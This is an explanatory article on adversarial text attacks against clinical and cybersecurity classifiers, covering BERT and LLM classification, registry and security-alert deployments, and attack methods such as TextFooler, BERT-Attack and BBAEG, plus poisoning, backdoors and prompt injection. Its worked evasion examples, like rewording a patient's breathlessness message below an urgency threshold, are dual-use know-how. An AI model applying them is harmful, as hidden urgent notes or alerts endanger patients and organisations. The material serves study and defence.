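# Adversarial text attacks on clinical and cybersecurity text classifiers

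## How a text classifier reads a note or a report, and how it can be misled

An adversarial text attack deliberately changes or fabricates a text so that a text classifier labels it wrongly. A text classifier is a computer model that reads a text and assigns it one or more labels, usually with a score for each. Hospitals use classifiers on clinical notes and pathology reports, and security teams use them on alerts and reports of new threats. In both settings, the label often determines what a person looks at first, which both professions call triage. Someone who can change the label can therefore hide an urgent text or push a harmless one to the front of the queue.

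In one invented example, a hospital wants its classifier to flag every note that describes a fall. A nurse writes, "Pt found on floor by bed 03:10, denies hitting head, on warfarin, neuro obs started." (Warfarin slows clotting, so a minor knock to the head can cause a serious bleed.) In a second invented example, a security team wants its classifier to mark the bulletins that need action today. A software maker publishes a bulletin that reads, "A flaw in the login page of the Norvane gateway lets a remote user run commands without a password. Attacks seen since Tuesday."

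### From words to a label

Both organisations might use a BERT-type model. BERT is a transformer, the neural network design also used in today's large language models. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model turns a text into a label.

A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word such as "floor" stays whole, but a drug name or a misspelt word may break into several fragments. A typing error that wouldn't confuse a nurse can therefore give the model quite different tokens. The program also puts a special marker before the first token. Each token then becomes a list of 768 numbers (in the smaller of BERT's two versions) that encodes the token and its position.

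Twelve layers of the network rework these lists. Each layer uses an operation called attention to update each token's numbers with those of all the other tokens, in proportions that the network computes separately for each text. In the nurse's note, the numbers for "head" come to depend on "denies", which comes before it, and on "neuro obs", which comes after. In the bulletin, the numbers for "password" come to depend on "without".

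After the last layer the classifier uses only the list that belongs to the marker at the front, which by now depends on the whole text. Call this list C. A final table of weights, W, has one row for each label, and multiplying C by W gives one raw score z for each label. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

$$z = CW^{\top}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

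Suppose the nurse's note gets a raw score of 2.0 for "fall" and −0.2 for "no fall". Softmax turns these into a score of 0.90 for "fall". If the bulletin gets raw scores of 1.1 for "urgent" and 0.3 for "routine", its softmax score for "urgent" is 0.69.

The hospital turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold. If it chooses 0.5, the note gets the label "fall" and goes to the safety team. Some systems use two thresholds. SpamBayes, an early spam filter described in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), compares each email's score with an upper and a lower limit and sorts the email into spam, legitimate or unsure. With limits of 0.8 and 0.4, the bulletin's score of 0.69 would make it "unsure", and an analyst would decide. To get the bulletin ignored, an attacker has to bring that score below 0.4. Getting the nurse's note ignored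 requires closing the gap of 2.2 between its two raw scores.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in a large body of text (800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia), hid most of them, and trained BERT to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The second round, fine-tuning, needs texts that people have already labelled, such as a few thousand old notes that staff have marked as "fall" or "no fall". Fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million weights, but Devlin and colleagues could reproduce each of their results in an hour or less on a single Google AI processor. The fine-tuned model does only one task. The hospital's fall classifier has no labels for vulnerability bulletins, so the security team has to fine-tune its own model.

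### Asking a large language model to classify

A large language model (LLM) is a large transformer that generates text, and it can classify notes without fine-tuning. The hospital gives the model a note, asks whether the patient in it has fallen, and uses the "yes" or "no" answer as the label. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, trace this practice to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could take on a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. An LLM of this kind learns to predict each token from only the tokens before it, whereas BERT uses the tokens on both sides.

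According to Guruprakash and Krithika, an LLM's answer can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of its examples, and even between two runs of the same prompt. They still recommend BERT-type models when the input is limited in length and the output is a label. A BERT-type classifier scores every text, while an LLM produces words, so an organisation that wants a threshold must either ask the LLM to state its confidence or use the probability it gave to the word "yes".

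The larger difference for an attacker is that a sentence in a note could give an LLM a new task, because an LLM takes its task from text. The fall classifier's one task is fixed, whatever the note contains.

### Counting mistakes

Both kinds of classifier make mistakes with no attacker involved. Suppose that the hospital runs its fall classifier on 1,000 notes, of which 50 really describe a fall:

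| | Classifier flags the note | Classifier does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Note describes a fall | 40 | 10 |
| Note does not describe a fall | 20 | 930 |

The 20 notes that the classifier flagged without cause are false positives, and the 10 falls that it missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are true cases, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The F1 score combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

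$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.73$$

Accuracy, the share of all notes that the classifier gets right, is 97%. That is only two percentage points better than a program that never flagged anything, which would be right on 950 of the 1,000 notes but miss every fall.

Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. At a lower threshold, the hospital's classifier might catch 45 of the 50 falls but raise 80 false alarms. Recall would rise to 90%, while precision would drop to 36% and F1 to 0.51. The hospital could still reasonably prefer the lower threshold, because F1 gives a missed fall the same weight as a false alarm that wastes a minute of a nurse's time.

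There are two ways to average a classifier's performance over many labels. A micro average pools all decisions before computing the score, while a macro average is the mean of the scores for each label. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.90 on a label that occurs in thousands of notes and 0.30 on a label for a rare drug reaction that occurs in a few dozen. The macro F1 is 0.60, but the micro F1 stays close to 0.90 and barely reflects the failure on the rare label.

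### Mistakes that somebody causes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the model misclassifies it, even though its correct label is still the same. If a reworded version of the nurse's note still plainly describes a fall but the score drops from 0.90 to 0.35, the new note is an adversarial example. If the rewording removes the fall, the correct label changes too, so the new note is not an adversarial example.

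The best-known adversarial examples are images, but the research started with text. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date it to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a simple filter while leaving it readable. Wide interest came a decade later, after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made deep networks mislabel images through changes that people could hardly see, and coined the term "adversarial examples". These changes were calculated rather than random. In their tests on handwritten digits, a network still read about half the digits correctly after random noise had made them almost unreadable, but much smaller calculated changes made it misread all of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, call such changes "small but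 intentionally worst-case perturbations". The methods could not be applied directly to text because, as *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (2017) points out, text is discrete and meaningful, so a word can only be replaced by another word, whereas a pixel can be made slightly darker. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, made an early attempt on film reviews. By changing about 9 words in reviews of about 71 words, they made a neural network misclassify all 2,000 reviews, though the network had been trained on these same reviews, and their algorithm did not check that an altered review still made sense. More recently, *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses LLMs to reword the text, aiming to keep it natural and close to the original in meaning, and tests the results on two other LLMs, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

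Changing a text on its way to the model is only one form of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur.

An evasion attack targets a trained model by changing its input text. For example, an attacker rewords the bulletin so that its "urgent" score falls below the lower limit, even though an analyst would still act on it the same day.

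In a prompt injection, an LLM treats text inside the material it is reading as an instruction. This can happen when a security team asks an LLM about a bulletin written by an outsider, because the model receives the question and the bulletin as one sequence of tokens and can follow a sentence planted in the bulletin instead of answering the question.

Poisoning means adding false or mislabelled examples to a model's training data. If enough old notes about falls are labelled "no fall" in that data, the model will miss falls in new, unaltered notes.

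A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model misclassify text only when it contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The attacker adds the trigger to training examples that have the wrong label, then inserts it into the text they want misclassified.

A backdoor requires more access than the other attacks, because the attacker must influence both the training data and the text the model later reads. But it is harder to notice. Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary measures such as precision and recall. They cite an attack on a spam filter in which researchers added "spam" emails full of words from legitimate mail to the training data, causing the filter to block legitimate mail. A model with a backdoor can still score well on these measures because the test texts do not contain the trigger.

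### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters and can use them to calculate how strongly each token pushes the score up or down, and so where a change would do the most damage. Few outsiders have such access, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study this kind of attack is to prepare for the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and can at most submit texts and see the answers. If the system returns scores, a drop from 0.90 to 0.74 shows the attacker that a change helped. If it returns only the label, the attacker can't see any progress until the score crosses the threshold. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also build a substitute model, work out the changes on it without querying the target, and then try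 them on the target. This often works, and Szegedy and colleagues found that many images made to fool one network also fooled others trained on different data. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its design but not its parameters.

Biggio and Roli argue that even a "black-box" attacker always knows what task the classifier performs and can infer from that what kind of data it was trained on, so the term can overstate the attacker's ignorance. For example, anyone who knows that a hospital screens notes for falls can guess that the word "floor" affects the result.

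### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on texts that nobody has tampered with. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts, correctly classified before, that the model gets wrong afterwards. The two have different denominators, and ten texts are enough to show what follows from that. Suppose that three models classify the same ten notes, and an attacker then alters every note that a model got right:

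| | Right before the attack | Of these, wrong afterwards | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 6 | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| Model B | 6 | 2 | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| Model C | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

Model A is the obvious choice for clean notes, but model B gets more notes right under attack. Biggio and Roli make the same point with two hypothetical classifiers whose ranking reverses as the attack grows stronger. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader also knows how much the attacker was allowed to change.

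Model C is useless even though its attack success rate is a perfect 0%. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) describe a similar model in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*. They credit it with remarkable resilience because no attack on it succeeded, although it classified at most 35% of the texts correctly before any attack.

Their paper also shows how much the attack success rate depends on its denominator. In one of their tests, a model classified 48 of 100 texts correctly, and the attack turned 45 of those 48 into errors. Accuracy fell from 48% to 3%, and the attack success rate was 45 out of 48, or 93.75%. But one of the two formulas that Gidatkar and colleagues give for the success rate divides by all the texts, which would give 45% here.

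## Where these classifiers are used and what depends on their labels

The nurse's note and the Norvane bulletin are invented, but cancer registries already use classifiers to make this kind of decision about real reports every day, and their staff depend on the labels. Other classifiers have only been piloted, meaning that an organisation has tried a model on its own texts before relying on it. Many more exist only as published experiments. A wrong label does harm only if a person or a program acts on it, so an experiment is weak evidence of present danger, even when the model scores highly.

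### Cancer registries

A cancer registry records every cancer diagnosed in a region. Its main source is the pathology report, a pathologist's free-text description of a tissue sample. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) runs the SEER programme, which combines data from registries that cover about 48% of the population and more than 850,000 new cancers a year, according to slides NCI presented in 2024. NCI and Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built models to determine whether a report describes a cancer that the registry must record and which codes that cancer gets.

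Since November 2023, most facilities in Kentucky have sent the state's registry all their pathology reports, according to *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on reports from Seattle labels each one reportable or non-reportable. A specialist then skims the reportable ones and puts each into a category, and a second specialist links it to the patient's record if there is one. Nobody checks the reports that the model labels non-reportable.

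The model is a hierarchical self-attention network (HiSAN). Like BERT, it uses attention, but it is trained only on pathology reports. It reached 98.6% accuracy on Seattle's reports and did worse in Kentucky, where laboratories word reports differently. In a test on about 418,000 reports, it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the non-reportable ones. Hands and colleagues trained a replacement on 1.38 million Kentucky reports, which reduced that figure to 9.7% and the share of reportable cancers missed from 1.0% to 0.3%. The Seattle model was still in production when they wrote.

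They tried three versions of the replacement, which differed in how heavily training penalised a missed cancer:

| Extra weight on missed cancers | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.971 |
| 15 to 1 | 0.3% | 9.7% | 0.922 |
| 30 to 1 | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.901 |

They chose the version with the lowest miss rate among those that kept false alarms under 10%. This was the middle version, although the first has the best F1.

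The miss rates are probably too low for both models. About half of the test reports had been rejected by the Seattle model, and the test counts all of these as truly non-reportable, so any cancer that model missed is recorded as a correct rejection. Reviewers reread 300 of the "non-reportable" reports, including 243 that the Seattle model had rejected. They found one overlooked cancer, but none among the 243, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.2%. A registry combines about 3.6 records for each case, so missing one report doesn't necessarily mean missing the patient.

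For the second decision, SEER's registries use a model built into their shared data system, following a procedure described in NCI (2023). The model proposes four codes for the tumour: its site, histology (the type of cell), behaviour (such as benign or malignant) and laterality (left or right). It also marks whether each code is certain enough. If all four are, the software files them without a human coder, though it selects 10% for a quality check. Otherwise, the report goes to a coder, who can use the model's two best guesses. The software then tries to match the codes to a cancer already on file, and a report without a match may be a new case. Twice a year, registries send texts and codes back to the developers as training data.

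SEER requires at least 97% accuracy before a model may do this work, according to Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*. Their research model meets the requirement by abstaining. For each field it has one extra label that means "no answer", and training teaches it to choose that label when it would otherwise be wrong too often. They trained and tested it on 1.04 million reports:

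| Field | Possible labels | Accuracy if it must answer | Accuracy when it may abstain | Reports on which it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% |
| Histology | 599 | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
| Laterality | 7 | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% |
| Behaviour | 4 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| All five together | – | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

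The model fills in all five fields for only 13% of reports. If its abstentions were independent across fields, the figure would be about 4%, so the model tends to abstain on several fields of the same difficult reports. It answers mainly on common cancers. It gave a histology for 40% of ductal carcinomas of the breast but only 12% of adenocarcinomas of the lung, and it never assigned the label for mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma. The 97% therefore applies to the easier reports. Some of the others don't contain the information at all, and registrars took the correct code from a different document.

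The production system does better, using a HiSAN model that can also abstain. According to NCI's 2024 slides, it codes 23–27% of reports with more than 98% accuracy in 19 registries, saving about 14,000 staff hours a year. *Path-BigBird*, a study of a possible successor, gives the share as about 25%. In September 2024, Hanson (2024), who leads the biostatistics group at Oak Ridge, reported about 32%, or 270,000 reports. That implies a total of about 840,000 reports, which is close to the yearly number of new cancers, so the percentage may refer to cases. NCI wanted to reach 50% by the end of 2024. It is unclear whether it met that target, but in March 2026 *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* still described registries as heavily dependent on manual work.

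The British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada routinely uses an LLM alongside BERT-type models to classify reports. *ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how two automatic filters first reduce about 600,000 reports a year to the roughly 90,000 that the registry must record. ELM then assigns each report to one of 19 tumour groups, which determines which specialised registrar gets the case. Six fine-tuned BERT-type models vote, and their label stands if at least five agree and the group isn't one of four known to be difficult. Otherwise, Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter LLM, classifies the report, usually choosing from two to four likely groups. The LLM settles 15–20% of reports. Staff focus their review on those reports, the difficult groups and a random 5%.

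On 2,058 test reports, the LLM alone had an F1 of 0.88, the six models 0.91 and the full system 0.94. Gondara and colleagues only estimate the F1 of the old rule-based software, at 0.64, from the registry's operational data. They say that manual review has fallen by 60–70% and that quarterly audits show no increase in errors. They also claim that the system saves 900 hours a year, which can't be right if some review remains, because manual review used to take 800 to 900 hours in total. A cut of 60–70% would save 480 to 630 hours.

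### Why long texts are a problem

Each of the six models in British Columbia can process only 512 tokens, the most that a BERT-type model accepts, so three take the beginning of a report and three take the end. Gondara and colleagues chose this split because the diagnosis is usually at the top and the pathologist's comments at the bottom, with descriptions of the specimen in between. If a report is longer than 1,024 tokens, no model in the vote processes the middle.

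The reason for such limits is the cost of attention. Every token draws on every other token, so a text of *n* tokens requires *n*² comparisons in each layer. For 512 tokens that is about 262,000. For 4,096 tokens it is 16.8 million, which is 64 times the work for a text eight times as long. Guruprakash and Krithika describe two designs, Longformer and BigBird, that avoid most of this work. Each token attends only to a window of *w* neighbours and to a few global tokens, *g* in number, that remain visible from everywhere:

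$$\text{full attention: } n^2 \qquad\qquad \text{sparse attention: roughly } n\,(w+g)$$

If *w* and *g* add up to 512, the text of 4,096 tokens needs 2.1 million comparisons, an eighth of the full number.

*Path-BigBird* applies this design to SEER's reports. It improves modestly on HiSAN, with a macro F1 for histology of 0.37 against 0.33 in NCI's slides. Text length is probably not the main obstacle to classifying histology, since HiSAN can already process far more text than BERT and a macro average mostly reflects the many rare tumour types. In Kentucky, the model reads up to 3,000 words per report. The average test report has 351 words, and only about one in a thousand exceeds that limit. The longest has 22,774 words, so the model reads at most 13% of it.

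Hospital records are harder to classify, because the answer may be spread across several documents written years apart. Domingo-Aldama, Merino Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health records for atrial fibrillation cohort generation*, tried to find patients with this irregular heartbeat for a study. The task was to decide from a patient's discharge reports whether the condition had returned or become permanent between one month and two years after it began, and to label the case "progression", "non-progression" or "unknown". Hand-written rules, combined with two small language models, got 82% right. The best LLM got 79%, a difference of about three patients in a test set of 108. The LLMs had trouble with long inputs, even though their context windows are much larger than BERT's, and did better when the prompts split the task into steps.

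Text outside the classifier's input can't affect the label, however clearly it is written. If the note about the fall comes at the end of a long record and the input ends before it, the classifier won't flag the fall, even without an attack.

### Hospital pilots and experiments

In some pilots, a person makes the decision. *DeepPhe-CR* is a set of language tools that extract details of a cancer from clinical text and suggest them to a registrar, who does the coding. Its developers have installed it in the Kentucky registry's software as a first demonstration. They aimed for an F1 of 0.75, far below what SEER requires of a model that works alone, because the registrar can correct the output. The US Veterans Health Administration is testing software from the same family as SEER's. NCI reports an F1 of 0.95 for identifying reportable cancers in about 1.08 million records from 2006 to 2018. For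 individual cancers, the F1 ranges from 0.72 for uterine cancer to 0.99 for breast cancer.

Risk prediction models forecast what will happen to a patient instead of coding what the text already states. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, trained a BERT-type model called NYUTron on its own clinical notes. Among other tasks, NYUTron uses a discharge note to estimate whether the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. The group ran it on current patients without using the predictions in their care, so this too counts as a pilot. In regular use, staff could give a patient with a high score an earlier follow-up appointment. Whoever books that appointment may see only the score and not the note.

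Classifiers for ICD coding also read discharge summaries, and they assign ICD codes for the patient's diagnoses, often several from a list of many thousands. The codes then go into bills, statistics and research. Domingo-Aldama and colleagues point out that coding by hand produces errors and gaps, which is a large part of the case for automating it. *Automated Tumor International Classification of Diseases Coding of Real-World Pathology Reports* (2026) tests LLMs that a hospital can run on its own computers, to judge whether they could go into clinical use. The models assign codes from the cancer version of the ICD to pathology reports, so the results reveal little about discharge summaries. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that healthcare staff control what a model reads, and this applies to the people who write discharge summaries and pathology reports.

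Hospitals can also use a classifier to sort the messages that patients send through an online portal. The label might be "urgent", "prescription" or "appointment", and it determines whether a message goes to a nurse, a doctor or a clerk. This happens before anyone at the hospital has read the message, so a wrong label could put a patient with chest pain in the queue for appointments. It is unclear how many hospitals leave this sorting to a model.

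### Security teams

The evidence from security is mostly experimental. Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they use, and much of it arrives as free text. A relevance filter labels each item as relevant to the organisation or not. Analysts read the items labelled relevant, and the rest may go unread, much like the rejected reports in Kentucky.

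Hidayatulloh, Topiq and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid BERT–BiLSTM Architecture for Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence Classification*, argue that analysts can't keep up with the volume of threat reports by hand and that the delay wastes early warnings. Their model sorts reports into categories such as phishing, ransomware and data theft. It passes BERT's output to a BiLSTM, a second network that processes the text in order, both forwards and backwards, to follow the stages of an attack. The combination beat either network alone on accuracy and macro F1. However, the reports came from a public dataset, and a security team's own feed is likely to be messier.

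A finer task is to match sentences to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. A sentence about an email with an infected attachment gets the label for that technique. Security engineers use these labels to decide which behaviour their monitoring should look for. TRAM, an open-source tool from a MITRE research centre, matches the text of a report to candidate techniques, which an analyst accepts or corrects before they are used. It is hard to know how many teams use TRAM or how carefully they check the matches it produces.

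Chhetri and Siami Namin (2025), in *The Application of Transformer-Based Models for Predicting Consequences of Cyber Attacks*, use BERT on another MITRE catalogue, which describes types of software weakness. The labels are the possible consequences: loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability or access control, or something else. A weakness can have several of these at once, so softmax, whose shares must add up to one, doesn't fit. Each raw score z instead goes through its own sigmoid function:

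$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

The model reads up to 256 tokens, enough for the longer descriptions in the catalogue. Chhetri and Siami Namin report an accuracy of 97.2%. Such labels could help a team decide which weaknesses to deal with first.

Employees can also forward emails they distrust to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. A classifier can then label each email as phishing, spam or harmless. If the label is "harmless", the software may close the case before any specialist sees the email.

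Alerts from monitoring software reach a SOC in far larger numbers. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes thousands per team per day, with one to five minutes for each. At one minute each, 3,000 alerts would take 50 hours. In the paper's system, a program first turns each alert into a uniform record of network addresses, process names and similar details. An LLM in the cloud then classifies the alert by general type of threat and passes it to a specialised model on the organisation's own machines. The specialised model writes a few lines of reasoning and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical.

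In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the rating was right for 94.2% of alerts. At 3,000 alerts a day, that would leave about 174 with the wrong rating. Response software can use the output directly, so a label could trigger or prevent an action before an analyst looks at the alert. Zhao and colleagues say that a secure installation needs human review.

### Have LLMs taken over?

LLMs have not replaced smaller models in the registries. Hands and colleagues say LLMs are hard to use there because privacy rules are strict, graphics processors are too few, and there is no scalable way to check for invented answers. British Columbia runs its LLM locally to protect privacy and uses it only for the harder reports to save computing time. The six smaller models together take about 0.6 seconds per report, while the LLM takes two to three. The LLM was also less accurate by itself, but it was a small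 model from 2024 choosing among all 19 groups without guidance, and a stronger one might do better.

Experiments have moved faster, and Domingo-Aldama and colleagues, the 2026 study of tumour coding, and Zhao and colleagues all start from LLMs. One practical reason to use an LLM for alerts is that it can explain its label, and an auditor may ask for the explanation. The alert experiments don't measure how many labels a SOC would act on before an analyst had read the alert. The Kentucky and British Columbia registries have at least published which reports their staff review.

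| Use | Text that goes in | Label that comes out | Who or what acts on it | Does a person read the text first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry filter (Kentucky) | Pathology report | Reportable or non-reportable | Specialists process the reportable ones | No, and nobody checks the rejected ones |
| Registry coding (SEER) | Pathology report | Site, histology, behaviour, laterality | Registry software | Only if the model is unsure or the quality check selects it |
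| Tumour groups (British Columbia) | Reportable pathology report | One of 19 groups | Specialised registrar | Staff review disputed and difficult cases and a 5% sample |
| Assisted coding (DeepPhe-CR) | Clinical text about a cancer | Suggested details | Registrar | Yes |
| Risk prediction (NYUTron) | Discharge note | Risk of return within 30 days | Nobody during the pilot; later, staff who plan follow-up | Yes, its author |
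| ICD coding | Discharge summary | ICD codes | Billing and statistics departments | Its author does; a coder may |
| Patient messages | Portal message | Urgency or topic | Nurse, doctor or clerk | No |
| Patient cohorts | A patient's discharge reports | Progression, non-progression or unknown | Researchers | Only if the researchers check |
| CTI filter | Bulletin or threat report | Relevant or not | Analysts read what passes | No |
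| ATT&CK mapping (TRAM) | Sentences of a threat report | Technique | Security engineers | Yes, if the analyst checks the proposal |
| Phishing reports | Forwarded email | Phishing, spam or harmless | Analyst or software | The employee does; a specialist may not |
| Alert triage | Alert record | Risk level and type of threat | Analyst or response software | Depends on how much the SOC automates |

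## What counts as an adversarial change to a clinical or security text

Anyone who can edit a nurse's note can change a hospital classifier's output to "no fall" by deleting the words "found on floor by bed". This edit creates a false record rather than an adversarial example, because "no fall" is a fair reading of the remaining text.

### The formal test

Call the original text x, the altered text x′ and the classifier f. Let c(x) be the correct label, meaning the one that a competent person would assign under the rules of the task. The altered text is an adversarial example if

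$$f(x)=y,\qquad f(x')\neq y,\qquad d(x,x')\le \varepsilon,\qquad c(x)=c(x')=y$$

A change is adversarial if the model classifies the original text correctly but the altered text incorrectly, the distance d between the two texts stays within a limit ε, and the original label is still correct for the altered text. The distance can be a count of changed words or characters, or a score for the difference in meaning.

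A program can check the first three conditions by running the model twice and measuring the distance. A clinician, a coder or a security analyst has to judge the last one, and published definitions often leave it out of their formulas. Gidatkar and colleagues require only that the model's answer changes and that the distance stays within the limit. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, also set a minimum similarity, but they state outside the formula that people should still give the altered text its original label. Both formulas use a small distance in place of a check that the label is still correct.

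The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the correct label changes. Changing two letters turns "hypertension" (high blood pressure) into "hypotension" (low blood pressure), while a complete rewrite of the Norvane bulletin can leave it just as urgent. The correct label can also change when the meaning stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but can change its correct label.

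Morris and colleagues sort the limits that researchers place on altered texts into four kinds: the text must keep its meaning, its grammar must get no worse, most of its characters must stay the same, and readers must not suspect tampering. Which of these limits matter depends on the text. For example, the clinical note "Pt found on floor" is already ungrammatical, and a polished sentence in it would look stranger than another abbreviation.

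### Replacing words one at a time

Jin and colleagues built TextFooler, a black-box attack that became a standard method for replacing words, though it needs the classifier's scores. A hospital's classifier might score patients' messages for urgency, with a threshold of 0.5, and give "worsening breathlessness at rest" a score of 0.91.

The attack first ranks the words by how far the score falls when it removes each one:

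$$I(w_i)=f_y(x)-f_y(x\setminus w_i)$$

Here f_y is the score for the correct label, and x∖w is the text without the word w. Removing "breathlessness" lowers the score to 0.55, so that word has an importance of 0.36. Removing "worsening" lowers it to 0.62, which gives an importance of 0.29. Suppose "rest" matters much less. TextFooler skips very common words such as "at" to protect the grammar.

The attack then looks for replacements for the most important word. Every word in its vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, a and b:

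$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words, all with a cosine of at least 0.7, and discards those that are a different part of speech from the original word. It then puts each remaining word into the sentence, uses a second model to embed the old and new sentences, and discards the word if the cosine between the two embeddings is too low.

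The attack submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them change the label, the attack keeps whichever of those is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. The best replacement for "breathlessness" is "dyspnoea", the medical term, which lowers the score to 0.70. The message is still labelled urgent, so the attack moves on to "worsening". Replacing that with "progressive" lowers the score to 0.46, and the classifier no longer labels the message urgent.

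"Progressive dyspnoea at rest" describes the same complaint, and a doctor would see the patient just as quickly, so this is an adversarial example. A model trained on patients' own messages could plausibly make such a mistake, because few patients write "dyspnoea". But the attack changed two of the four words, so a limit of one word in five would have ruled out the new message even though its meaning is intact.

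Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to replace. When Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Longer texts took more queries to attack, with an average of 166 for a 20-word sentence and 4,403 for an 885-word news article.

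### Other sources of replacements

TextFooler looks up the same neighbours for a word wherever it occurs, so "discharge" gets the same candidate replacements in "discharge from the wound" as in "discharge from hospital". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its candidates from a second BERT model, which can use the surrounding words. It ranks words by replacing each one with a mask marker instead of deleting it. When it looks for replacements, it leaves the original word visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would score "dog" just as highly.

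On long film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a model's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words (4.4% versus 6.1%) and made fewer queries per review (454 versus 1,134). But Li and colleagues note that BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. They use a dictionary to remove antonyms when the task is to judge sentiment, and don't mention doing so for other tasks. In a clinical note, "increased" and "decreased" fit the same gap equally well, so the attack could swap them and reverse the meaning.

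In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) use a genetic algorithm, which keeps many sets of replacements at once, combines the best ones and makes random changes to them. In the best case, it cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an older attack that also uses BERT, cut it to 27.6%. However, the new method changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and drops the safeguards on similarity and part of speech, so its larger effect may partly reflect a looser definition of a successful attack.

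Character edits swap, add or remove letters so that a word splits into unfamiliar tokens. Typing errors are so common in clinical notes that they arouse little suspicion, and researchers have tested them alone on models that assign ICD codes. Character edits are much more likely to change the meaning of a drug dose or a software version number, where a reader cannot recover the original character.

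### A method made for medical text

General-purpose attacks handle medical terms badly because many consist of several words. In one sentence, BAE changed "pulmonary eosinophilia", a build-up of certain white blood cells in the lungs, to "pulmonary disease", and "clozapine", an antipsychotic drug, to "hydrochloride". *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) therefore treats medical names separately. It finds the names of drugs and diseases, looks them up in the reference databases DrugBank and MeSH, and replaces the whole name with a listed synonym. It replaces ordinary words with BERT's suggestions if the part of speech matches and the new sentence's similarity to the original is at least 0.75. If this doesn't fool the classifier, it swaps two letters of a word or attaches stray characters to it. If that also fails, it spells out numbers, so that "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old".

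Mondal tested six models on whether a sentence reports an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. One test set consisted of tweets, and the other of sentences from a standard research collection. The table gives the accuracy on the second set. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the attack success rate they imply for BBAEG:

| Model | Before attack | After TextFooler | After BAE | After BBAEG | Implied success rate of BBAEG |
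|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN (an older attention network) | 83% | 46% | 43% | 31% | 63% |
| BERT | 85% | 59% | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| RoBERTa (BERT with longer training) | 86% | 75% | 74% | 70% | 19% |
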